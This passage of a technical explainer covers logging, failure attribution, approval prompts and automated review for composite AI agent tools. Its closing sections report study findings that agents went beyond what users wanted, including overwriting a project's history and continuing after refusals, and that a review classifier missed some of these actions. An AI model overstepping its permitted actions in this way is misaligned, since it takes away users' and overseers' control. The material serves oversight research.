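n=2  previous=7c1e  drop_incomplete  in=1000  out=920   hash=b90a
n=3  previous=b90a  convert_and_sum  total=101200       hash=52d4
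```

If someone changes 920 to 1,000, entry 2 will no longer hash to `b90a`, and anyone who recalculates the hash will notice. The person who made the change could replace that hash, but then entry 3 would contain the wrong previous hash. Recalculating entry 3 as well would take a computer only a moment and make the chain consistent again, but the chain would no longer end in `52d4`.

Someone outside the server owner's control therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logger that relies on an outside witness to periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. The logger's creator, Brian Kuan, has a commercial interest in this idea because he hopes to fund the project by running a witness service. But the need for an outside copy follows from how hash chains work, and aiAuthZ also lets operators store the latest hash elsewhere.

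| What happens | Chain alone | Chain plus outside copy of the count and last hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 3, the newest | Missed | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recalculates the rest | Missed | Detected |
| The server logs a false count during the run | Missed | Missed |
| The server uploads files without logging it | Missed | Missed |

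The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the witness stored it. If the witness stores the hash at midnight, the server's owner can rewrite the day's entries until then.

Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. If the server signs its log and sends the operator a copy, the operator can't alter the copy undetected, and the server's owner can't easily disown it. But the owner can also sign an incomplete log. The three-entry chain above is valid even though it omits `publish`. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logger for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

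### Steps that nobody logged

Entries can be missing even when no one has been dishonest. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) adds that records are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress, and that several published designs let actions continue when logging fails. A stricter design "fails closed", which means it blocks an action until it has stored the record. The drawback is that `report_sales` would stop working whenever its log failed.

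The timing of the log entry also matters. If the server logs the upload beforehand, the log may list an upload that never happened. If it logs the upload afterwards, a crash in between leaves an upload with no entry. The server could write one entry before the upload and another after it. An auditor who found only the first would then know to check the shared folder.

An auditor needs a second record from a different source to test whether a log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm whose agent emails documents and keeps a log. Every external email must also pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that without such an independent record nobody can establish that the agent's log contains every action.

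For the sales tool, the independent record could be the shared folder's own access log. Suppose the company claims that `report_sales` logged every upload it made in October. Zhao's method allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*, if the folder's log shows an upload by the tool that the tool's log lacks.
- *Supported*, if the folder's log covers the whole month and every upload in it has a matching entry.
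- *Undecidable*, if the records can't settle the matter, for example because the folder's log for one week is missing.

The auditor should also check that each entry in the tool's log has a matching upload in the other log. An entry without one may be a failed attempt or a false record. Even a supported claim covers only this folder, because an upload to another destination might appear in neither log.

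A gateway between agents and tools can supply an independent record of the outer call. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability*, a gateway writes its own span when it refuses an agent's request to delete a customer's data. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. But a witness at the tool boundary would record only the call to `report_sales`, not what happened inside it.

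An inner step can leave an independent record only if it reaches another system. The database can log the query for orders, the bank the request for a rate, and the folder the upload. But `drop_incomplete` runs in the server's memory, so no other system records it. An auditor who doubts that it dropped exactly 80 orders can check only by obtaining the original orders and repeating the filter.

### Hiding how a step works

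The server's owner may have good reasons not to disclose all of this. The orders contain customers' details, and the bank may have offered its rate in confidence. The method may also be what the company sells. If `drop_incomplete` used a formula to predict which unshipped orders customers would cancel, competitors would want that formula.

Even if the code is secret, someone with enough pairs of inputs and outputs could work out what such a formula does. In *Provenance Views for Module Privacy*, Davidson, Khanna and colleagues (2010) studied how much of a provenance record an owner must hide to prevent this. They call a step Γ-private (gamma-private) if, for every input, the visible data are consistent with at least Γ different outputs. If Γ is 4, a reader has at most a one-in-four chance of guessing the output for any input.

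Their example is a step with two yes-or-no inputs and three yes-or-no outputs. Suppose it checks whether a customer has paid for an order and whether the order has shipped, then sets three flags, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Paid | Shipped | A: at least one is yes | B: at least one is no | C: both are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
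| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reader doesn't know the rules behind the flags. The owner can hide two of the five columns in several ways:

- With flags B and C hidden, the reader knows flag A for every order, but B and C could each be 0 or 1. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possible outputs, so Γ = 4.
- With "shipped" and flag B hidden, the reader knows that unpaid orders sometimes have A = 0 and C = 1, and sometimes the reverse, but can't tell which goes with shipping. Flag B could be either value in both cases. Paid orders also leave two visible combinations, so again there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible outputs.
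- With both inputs hidden, all three flags are visible, and only three combinations of them ever occur. Any input could have produced any of the three, so Γ = 3.

Hiding both inputs therefore protects this step less than hiding one input and one output. In general, the owner can assign a penalty to hiding each item and look for the selection that reaches the desired Γ with the lowest total penalty. Davidson and colleagues show that finding that selection is computationally hard for large workflows. In the sales report, hiding the number of orders going into and out of `drop_incomplete` should carry a high penalty, since the accountant needs those numbers most.

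This method hides values but leaves the connections between steps visible. A reader can still tell which step produced each visible item and whether one item depends on another. An owner who also wants to keep the arrangement of the steps confidential would need a different method.

A step whose workings are public can reveal data that the owner has hidden. Suppose the owner hides the sales total in euros but shows the exchange rate and the dollar total. Anyone can divide $101,200 by 1.10 and get €92,000. Davidson and colleagues found that in workflows with such public steps, protecting each private step separately is not enough. *A Propagation Model for Provenance Views of Public/Private Workflows* (2012) extends the hiding through the public steps. Here that would mean hiding the dollar total too, which would defeat the purpose of a sales report.

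The one-in-four limit also assumes that the reader considers every possible output equally likely. Someone who knows the business may guess much better. The 2012 paper acknowledges that Γ-privacy has shortcomings, but also that stronger guarantees such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, are difficult to use. Davidson and colleagues rejected noise for provenance because anyone reproducing a result needs the exact values.

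### Known steps on hidden data

If only the data are confidential, the procedure can be completely open. Dahl (2026), in *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows*, describes a system in which language models design an analysis without receiving any of the records:

1. The host application creates an empty database with the same tables and columns as the real one.
2. A model discusses the request with the user and writes a precise task.
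3. A model in another role tries out tool calls on the empty database until it finds a sequence that produces the requested outputs.
4. The host removes the calls that those outputs don't depend on and saves the others as a fixed pipeline.
5. The host runs the pipeline on the real data without calling a model.

The rule for the fourth step is

```
K = R ∪ ancestors(R)
```

where *R* is the set of calls that produce the chosen outputs, and *K* adds every earlier call whose results they use, directly or indirectly.

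Dahl tested the system on his own chess games. One task was to build a table of his fast games as Black with the first ten half-moves of each. The model made 14 calls, of which three failed and one was unnecessary, so the host kept ten. The first run on the real data returned 3,064 games. The moves had stray quotation marks around them, which the model couldn't have noticed because it never received the results. Dahl asked a model in an editing role to remove the quotation marks, and it changed one of the ten calls. He then ran the same ten calls on a shorter period of games, with four half-moves instead of ten, and got 1,158 games.

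In this system, a reviewer can read every call, including the text of the database queries, before any of them runs on private data. If the company built `report_sales` this way, `drop_incomplete` would appear as a condition in a query, and an accountant could object to that condition without access to any orders.

But the empty database makes some mistakes hard to find. The filter removes 80 of 1,000 orders from the real data, but an empty table has no orders to remove. Dahl describes a similar problem with a query that combines two tables. It returns nothing during development, but duplicates records once there is real data. He recommends testing on small public datasets with known answers.

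The rule for removing calls also assumes that every dependency shows up as one call using another's result. Suppose `approve_upload` only returned a confirmation, and `publish` took the total and the note directly from the earlier steps. No later call would use the confirmation, so the host would remove the approval as unnecessary. In the repaired sales graph, the total and the note pass through `approve_upload`, so the host would keep that call.

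The system also does not stop users from revealing private information themselves, for instance by describing the results when they ask for a follow-up analysis. The evidence so far comes from two applications in chess. Dahl did not compare the system with asking a model to write a script from the same table descriptions, and such a script could also run locally without a model.

### What an owner can disclose separately

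A server's owner can decide separately whether to disclose the order of the steps, their versions, their arguments and the data. The table also lists counts, which come from the data but reveal much less than the data itself.

| Part | In `report_sales` | Question it helps answer | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and connections | Six steps, six edges | Does any step drop orders or upload files? | The structure of a proprietary method |
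| Tool versions | `drop_incomplete` 2.0 | Has the procedure changed since July? | When the owner updates its software |
| Arguments | Quarter, rule for incomplete orders | Which settings applied? | Personal details or parts of the method |
| Counts | 1,000 orders in, 920 out | How much did the filter remove? | The size of the business |
| Data | The orders themselves | Did the filter follow its rule? | Customers' details |

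For most tools, the owner could disclose the order and versions of the inner steps to every operator at little risk. That information alone would reveal the upload. Counts should also be disclosed when the operator is the customer whose orders they describe, as in this case.

Arguments are harder to handle as a group, so the owner has to decide whether to disclose each one. An argument like "2026-Q3" is harmless, but others can contain a customer's name. In Dahl's pipelines, some arguments contain whole database queries, and disclosing those would reveal the method.

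The owner can keep the data private for now and still make it checkable later. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of each entry's contents, not the contents, so the operator can erase old contents and still verify the chain. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents by default and allows events to be disclosed one at a time. The owner of `report_sales` could log a hash of the full order list on 5 October and store the list encrypted.

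A plain hash does little to protect a short value. If the log contained a hash of the exchange rate, anyone could hash all 151 rates from 0.50 to 2.00 and find the match. The owner can prevent this by appending a long random number to the value before hashing it, and revealing that number only to someone entitled to the value.

If an accountant disputed the total in November, the owner could give an auditor the stored list and its random number. The auditor would calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the log. If the two hashes matched, the auditor would have the list that the server logged on 5 October, before clerks filled in the missing shipping dates, and could repeat the filter on it.

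## Finding the faulty step with and without a full record

An auditor who repeats the filter on the stored orders already suspects `drop_incomplete`. Auditors usually start with less, such as a complaint that the total looks low, and have to work out which step caused the problem. Researchers call this task failure attribution: a person or a model reads the log of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure and the agent or component that performed it. Researchers can test whether visible steps help with this task by varying the amount of detail in the logs.

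### Which step counts as the cause

In most benchmarks, the task is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose the company decides that orders without a shipping date do count as sales, so the correct total was $110,000. `convert_and_sum` correctly added up the 920 orders it received, and `publish` uploaded that total. Only a change to `drop_incomplete` would have produced the right total, so the decisive error is in that filter.

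Which step counts as faulty can depend on whether a later step was supposed to catch the mistake. For example, a seventh step, `check_total`, might compare the number of orders counted with the number fetched but still let the low total through. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the faulty step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while a later step still has the job of catching it, so they would name `check_total`. The company would probably want to fix both `check_total` and the step that made the mistake.

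Experts disagree about real runs too. Chen and colleagues had experts independently label 220 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the faulty step. The experts then settled the unclear cases together, so a method's answer may be defensible even if it differs from the final label.

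### Results on Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, which became the standard benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average nine steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-built system and average 29. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

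TRAIL, also from 2025, provides a classification of agent errors and a set of traces in which people have marked those errors, according to *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

Several later methods work out how the steps depend on one another before identifying the faulty one. CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, has a language model divide the log into subtasks and link the steps that share data. For each subtask, the model writes the conditions a correct result would have to meet. It then works backwards from the end of the run to find the subtasks, agents and steps that fell short. Finally, it checks whether each suspect step introduced the error or only passed it on.

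Deng and colleagues give an example from Who&When that resembles the missing orders. At step 12, an agent retrieves a table of the highest-earning films. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the table. At step 19, the system reports that the rankings share five films, when the correct number is six. DeFA links the three steps, compares the table with the second agent's use of it, and correctly identifies step 16 as the faulty one. It could not have done this from a log containing only the final count.

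The table shows how often each method identified the exact faulty step without access to the correct answer. AgenTracer is a small model trained on replayed runs and runs with planted faults. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Adaptive Influence Graphs method.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
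| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Deng and colleagues report a single figure of 52.7% for both groups of logs combined. The equivalent figure for Adaptive Influence Graphs is about 47%, although the two methods used different underlying models.

General-purpose models have also improved without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent commercial models to name the faulty step. The best score was 52.4% on short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case each log is worth 3.6 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 35.7% on long logs in this test, but at most 25.9% when Bakish and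 colleagues prompted it directly on all 58 long logs. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the model reading the log rather than from the log itself. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B, a small open model, to name the faulty step in short logs, it was right 11% to 14% of the time, depending on the prompt. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations found 47.6% of the faulty steps. The activations may therefore have contained useful information that was missing from the model's answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may also have learned where the labelled errors tend to occur.

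### Scores that don't require finding the error

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) treats the position of the labelled step as the main source of misleading scores, so it reports accuracy as the gain over a baseline that guesses from position alone.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a more serious version of this problem in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with one error planted in each run. DeFA identifies the right step in 80.3% of a sample of the benchmark's text runs. But in two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier that reads one step's reasoning at a time finds 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. Because the classifier can't compare a step with earlier ones, it finds them without checking whether they are wrong.

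In one of these systems, the method of planting errors also left no recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on labels marking the faulty steps scored almost perfectly. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by no more than 9.

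Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural failures. GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural failures. Both found 50.3% overall because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. The results on natural failures matter more to an operator who wants to diagnose real ones.

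### The same runs with and without inputs

Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced, but not the full instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They recorded every step's inputs, outputs and tool activity for their own benchmark, TraceElephant, along with a description of the task and the system. This let them give a model the same 220 failed runs with different parts of the record removed.

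| Record | Component named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

On the same runs and the same task, the full record raised the model's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 17% to 30%, which is the most direct evidence that a fuller record helps. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible component rose less, probably because a reader can often guess the component without knowing exactly when it went wrong.

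Even the outputs-only logs had an entry for every step, whereas the log of `report_sales` has only one line for the whole tool. From that line, an auditor can identify the tool but not the faulty step inside it. Reading the source code and rerunning the tool might reveal the step, as long as the data have not changed. Otherwise, the auditor needs a record of the steps to find the faulty one.

Even with a full record, the model still named the wrong step in 70% of the runs. Chen and colleagues also let it rerun parts of the task to check its diagnosis, but this solved only six more of the 220 cases.

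### Long logs

Accuracy falls sharply as runs get longer. On Who&When logs with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA identified the right step 17.2% of the time. Early mistakes are especially hard to find if their effects appear much later. Who&When's long logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. In TraceElephant's runs of the same system, the model found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

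A better arrangement of the same log can help. Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the short Who&When logs in several forms:

| Form of the log | Step named correctly |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 48.8% |
| Groups with summaries and links showing what later steps reused | 52.0% |
| A more flexible graph, which the model explores with tools | 55.2% |

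The full improvement is 11 more correct answers on 125 logs. Grouping helped two weaker models much more, raising one from 20.6% to 48.4% and the other from 19.8% to 45.2%. None of these forms adds evidence to the log. In the last two, a language model builds the links by reading the log, much as AgentTrails rebuilds dependencies from finished runs.

A graph can also make it harder to identify the faulty agent. When Wang and colleagues tested the parts of CHIEF separately on long logs, adding only the graph raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. They suggest that the dense graph overloaded the model when the model had no guidance on how to search it. The full CHIEF system reached 29.3% for the step and 77.6% for the agent. These figures come from a test in which the model had the correct answer to the original task.

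Composite tools produce short logs, but a system can also show a short view of a long log without discarding the details. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4, the model that explored the flexible graph answered from the graph alone in only 1.6% of cases. In the rest, it opened at least one original log entry, and usually several. For `report_sales`, the operator could start with the single call, expand it into six steps and then open the entry for `drop_incomplete`, but only if the server has recorded those steps.

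### Code tied to a task graph

Developers can also make faults easier to trace by linking code to steps before anything fails. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) does this for programs written by language models. A planner divides the problem into a graph and gives each node an identifier, a goal and a contract for its inputs and outputs. Models then write the code, and the system assigns every function and statement to exactly one node. It records test results and later repairs under that node's identifier.

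When a program fails, the system applies fixed rules to error messages, resource measurements and earlier checks to choose which node or branch of the graph to repair. It rewrites only that region and keeps the new version only if it does better on the tests. If the evidence doesn't point to any region, the system makes no repair.

Huang and colleagues tested this by planting one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder chose a region for 93 of them, and a manual check found the faulty node inside 88 of those regions. In a separate test on natural failures, the regions covered 22% of the graph's nodes on average. If they were about as large in the planted-fault test, a randomly chosen region would have contained the fault about a fifth of the time.

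This didn't lead to more repairs. AuditCoder fixed 85 of the 100 faults, while CodeSim and MapCoder, two systems without such records, fixed 87 and 86. Its repairs also used 8% to 13% more tokens than theirs. AuditCoder was about as good as CodeSim at writing programs. It solved 89.0% of 200 programming problems with one model and 89.5% with another, while CodeSim solved 87.0% and 88.5%. On a second benchmark, CodeSim was slightly ahead.

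The evidence therefore suggests that keeping such records doesn't reduce performance much, but not that it makes the programs better. The records should mainly help people who review or maintain the code, but Huang and colleagues did not measure that benefit. On average, 97% of a program's step records had all the required fields filled in. That doesn't show that the contents were right, and many of the checks relied on a language model's judgment.

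### Problems that should stay in one node

AuditCoder also gives a reason to keep some work together. Huang and colleagues compare ten attempts at each of two problems. The first breaks down naturally into stages such as parsing the input, building an intermediate structure and adding up the results, and all ten attempts succeeded. In the second, several constraints jointly determine which solutions are possible, and only one attempt succeeded. Each piece of code could look correct while discarding information that another piece needed. For such problems, Huang and colleagues suggest using a larger node, revising the graph or not choosing a region to repair.

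Two hand-picked problems can't show how common either kind is, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a company asks for a weekly staff rota and gives each day its own node. Every day might have enough staff even though one employee works seven days in a row. No single day's node is at fault, so an auditor who had to name one would be wrong. The company should treat the whole week as one node and check it against all the rules together. That node can still record the staff list, the rules and the finished rota.

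With `report_sales`, by contrast, an accountant can check the list of orders, the filter, the exchange rate and the sum separately, so there is little reason to treat them as one node for an audit.

### Correct answers from unacceptable steps

Failure attribution starts with a run already known to have failed, so it misses runs that produce a correct answer in an unacceptable way. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent tracing that a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

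To illustrate, suppose an employee asks for the European total in November, after clerks have filled in all the missing shipping dates. The company requires approval before any upload to a shared folder. `report_sales` returns $110,000, which is correct, and uploads the files without asking anyone. A test that compares only the answer would give the run full marks. An evaluation of the path would also check the steps:

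```
outcome   the total is $110,000                         pass
path      the orders came from the requested region     pass
path      the rate came from the requested quarter      pass
path      someone approved the upload beforehand        FAIL
```

With the one-line log, the evaluator could confirm the total but none of the three path checks. For example, the log shows that the employee asked for Europe, but not which orders the tool fetched.

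Researchers have begun to score paths directly. Shapiro and colleagues cite CORE, a benchmark that scores the whole sequence of tool calls instead of only the final state. They also cite work in which fixed checks on tool traces overturned rankings from simpler text checks and from language models acting as judges. The fixed checks found correctly formatted calls with the wrong arguments and tool use that an agent had made up.

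An evaluator can compare a run with a reference path or apply rules to its steps. A strict comparison penalizes harmless differences. In the PowerDAG tests, for instance, more than half of GPT-5.5's runs departed from the expert workflow, though nearly all of them succeeded. Rules such as "no upload without approval" allow different routes but detect only the problems that someone anticipated. A company could apply rules to every run and have a person examine a sample of the runs that depart from the usual path.

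### Measuring the auditability cost

Four simple measures can make the cost of wrapping easier to discuss. They are illustrations, not an established standard:

- the share of executed steps that the record contains
- the precision and recall of the recorded dependencies
- the share of past runs that someone can replay
- the auditor's time per fault found

Precision is the share of recorded dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of real dependencies that the record contains. For `report_sales`, the real dependencies between steps are the six edges of the workflow graph. Three of the four possible dependencies of the two results on the two inputs are also real, because the note doesn't depend on the region.

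The table compares the one-line log with two records of the unwrapped steps. In the middle column, the trace lists all six steps in the order they appear in the graph's description, and the reader assumes that each step depends on the one before it.

| Measure | One-line log | Trace read in time order | Steps with their data links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps recorded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
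| Links between steps, precision | – | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Links between steps, recall | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Links from inputs to results, precision | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Links from inputs to results, recall | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The dash marks precision as undefined because the one-line log has no links between inner steps. The log implies four links from inputs to results, and the one from the region to the note is false.

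The trace in the middle column has every step but is still misleading. For example, it suggests that `fetch_rate` depends on `drop_incomplete`, and it omits the link from `drop_incomplete` to `convert_and_sum`. A company that measured only the share of recorded steps would give this trace a perfect score.

The same measure can also give a good summary too low a score. If the one-line log included `found=1000 used=920`, it would still contain none of the six steps, although the accountant could find the answer in it. A developer could also raise the score by splitting simple steps into trivial ones, so someone should settle the list of steps before comparing records.

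The company could measure replay as the share of past runs that it can repeat with the same code and data. If it called `report_sales` 40 times in October and saved the orders and the exchange rate for 10 of those calls, it could replay 25% of them. A replay should block `publish` so that it doesn't upload the files again. When a step involves a language model, the company should also save the model's answer, because a second call might give a different one.

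Replaying a failed task can help find the faulty step, but it can take many tokens. A method called FAMAS repeats the task many times and looks for steps that tend to occur in the failures. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest step accuracy on long Who&When logs, 41.4%, with access to the correct answer. It used about 432,000 tokens per log, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF.

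The auditor's time per fault found should include time spent on faults the auditor never finds. In an invented example, auditors using one-line logs spend 300 minutes on ten faults and find two, which is 150 minutes per fault found. With full records, they spend more time in total, 400 minutes, but find eight, which is 50 minutes per fault found.

Only a test with people can supply numbers for this measure. The readers in TraceElephant and in the comparison of log formats were language models, and none of the studies described here gave human auditors the same run in both wrapped and unwrapped form. A suitable experiment would show each auditor a given run in only one form, since anyone who had already seen the other might know the answer. It would include runs without faults, to count false accusations. It would plant faults in a tool's code before the run, not in the finished log, so that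 signs of editing don't reveal them. It would also use both short and long runs, because a complete record is hardest to use when it has hundreds of entries.

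## Human approval, responsibility and record-keeping law

Auditors examine a run after it has finished, but a person approving a tool call has to judge it before it runs, often in a few seconds and with less information than the one-line log contains.

### What an approval covers

Before the assistant calls `report_sales`, the host application might show the employee this request:

```
Allow report_sales?
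region=Europe  quarter=2026-Q3
```

Clicking "Allow" permits all six inner steps, including the upload to the shared folder. The host application can't show a separate prompt for the upload, because it controls only whether the outer call runs. The employee must also decide before the tool has calculated anything, so nobody approves the figure of $101,200 before colleagues can read it.

The tool needs every permission that any of its steps needs:

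```
fetch_orders    read the order database
fetch_rate      read the bank's exchange rates
publish         write to the shared folder
report_sales    all of the above
```

The permissions to read orders and to write to the shared folder are riskier together than apart, because a tool needs both to copy orders into the folder. `report_sales` has both, so a bug or a malicious update could make it upload all 1,000 orders with the customers' details, and the request for approval would look the same.

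Scripts cause a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents use file systems, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking request authorizes whatever code the script contains. A user could open the script and read it, but usually can't read the code of a remote tool.

### Approving without reading

Asking for approval before every step would produce so many requests that employees would probably stop reading them. If the company ran the report 40 times in October, employees would get 240 requests, 200 of them for steps that only read data, calculate or write a draft note.

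Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% does not measure fatigue, however, because most requests may deserve approval, and a careful user would accept those too.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits before a study of permission requests. Three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine used AI agents daily. These answers are better evidence of inattention than an acceptance rate, but the sample is small and people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

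*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off all approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems. The reports leave out sessions that went well, so these figures can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

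Refusing a request can be uninformative too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the intended limit. An employee who refuses `report_sales` because of the upload might have the same experience, since the refusal doesn't specify which of the six steps was the problem.

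None of these studies measured how often people approve a harmful request that they would have refused after reading it.

Many deployed agents disclose little before they act. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed how agents ask for approval. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask the user whether to allow an action but give no context. Some products show the exact changes to a file or a summary of a plan, but most approval requests in deployed products show a raw one-line command.

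### Keeping the upload separate

The company could reduce the number of requests without hiding the upload by splitting `report_sales` into two tools. `prepare_report` would run the first five steps and save the total and the note as a private draft. `publish_report` would upload that draft. The host application would run `prepare_report` without asking, then show the employee something like this:

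```
Upload draft_31 to the folder Finance-Shared?
total      $101,200 (920 of 1,000 orders)
readers    14 people
undo       files can be deleted, but people may have read them
```

| Arrangement | Requests in October | What the employee learns before the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at every step | 240 | The name and arguments of each step |
| Ask once for `report_sales` | 40 | The region and the quarter |
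| Ask only before publishing | 40 | The total, the number of orders, the folder and its readers |
| "Always allow" `report_sales` | 1 | The region and the quarter, on the first run only |

Asking employees for approval only before publishing takes no more of their attention than asking once for the composite tool, and it gives them a draft to judge. It requires one extra model call per report. It also separates the permissions, because `publish_report` needs access to the draft but not to the order database. The approval should apply to the saved draft, so that later changes to the orders can't alter the approved total.

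*Let the Agent Do It?* supports this kind of design. It suggests that approval requests should show whether a user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. A host application could use MCP's annotations to decide which tools need an approval request, if the annotations are accurate.

Limited standing permissions can reduce the number of requests further. For example, an employee could allow uploads of sales reports to the finance folder and nowhere else. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets users set such boundaries instead of choosing between allowing one call and allowing everything. Participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests.

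*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules written by users with approval of each action and with automated review. It warns that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Suppose someone gives an outside consultant access to the finance folder in November. The October permission would then allow the assistant to disclose sales figures outside the company. The host application should ask the user for permission again when the folder's readers change.

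### Automated review

A model can also review actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and searches without review, as well as edits inside the project folder, which a user can inspect and reverse with version control. A separate classifier model reviews everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. It is instructed to judge an action's real effect, not just the text of the command. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier evaluates the script.

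This is the right principle for composite tools, but it works only if the reviewer can see the steps. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If `report_sales` runs on another company's server, the call contains only a region and a quarter, so the classifier would have no more evidence of an upload than the employee does.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the unwanted actions. Because the second sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed is about 9% to 30%. Auto mode appears to adapt its reviews to the risk of each action, although *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no deployed product that does so.

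In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. One user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrote the project's history. People could make the same mistake about `report_sales` by treating a request for a sales report as consent to share it.

An inner agent can also act without the user's consent when an outer agent passes it work. It receives the outer agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so the task appears fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs its check when the outer agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request, and again when the results come back.

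### Who answers for a hidden step

Suppose a vendor wrote `report_sales`, a software firm operates the host application, and the company uses both. An employee approves the call, and confidential figures end up in a folder that the consultant can read.

The vendor controlled the upload and could most easily have disclosed it. The software firm chose to connect the tool and decided what the approval request would say. The company chose the folder and gave the consultant access to it. The employee had only a region and a quarter to judge by, so it would be unreasonable to put most of the blame on the employee's approval.

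Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties between companies by principles that include control and foreseeability. If the vendor disclosed the upload in its description, the software firm and the company could have foreseen the problem and prevented it. If it didn't, the vendor bears much more of the responsibility under these principles. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the description as it stood on the day of the call and the version of the tool that ran.

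A similar analysis applies to the missing orders, but the company bears more of the responsibility because only it can decide what counts as a sale. If its accountants had accepted a documented rule about shipping dates, the vendor could fairly say that the tool worked as agreed.

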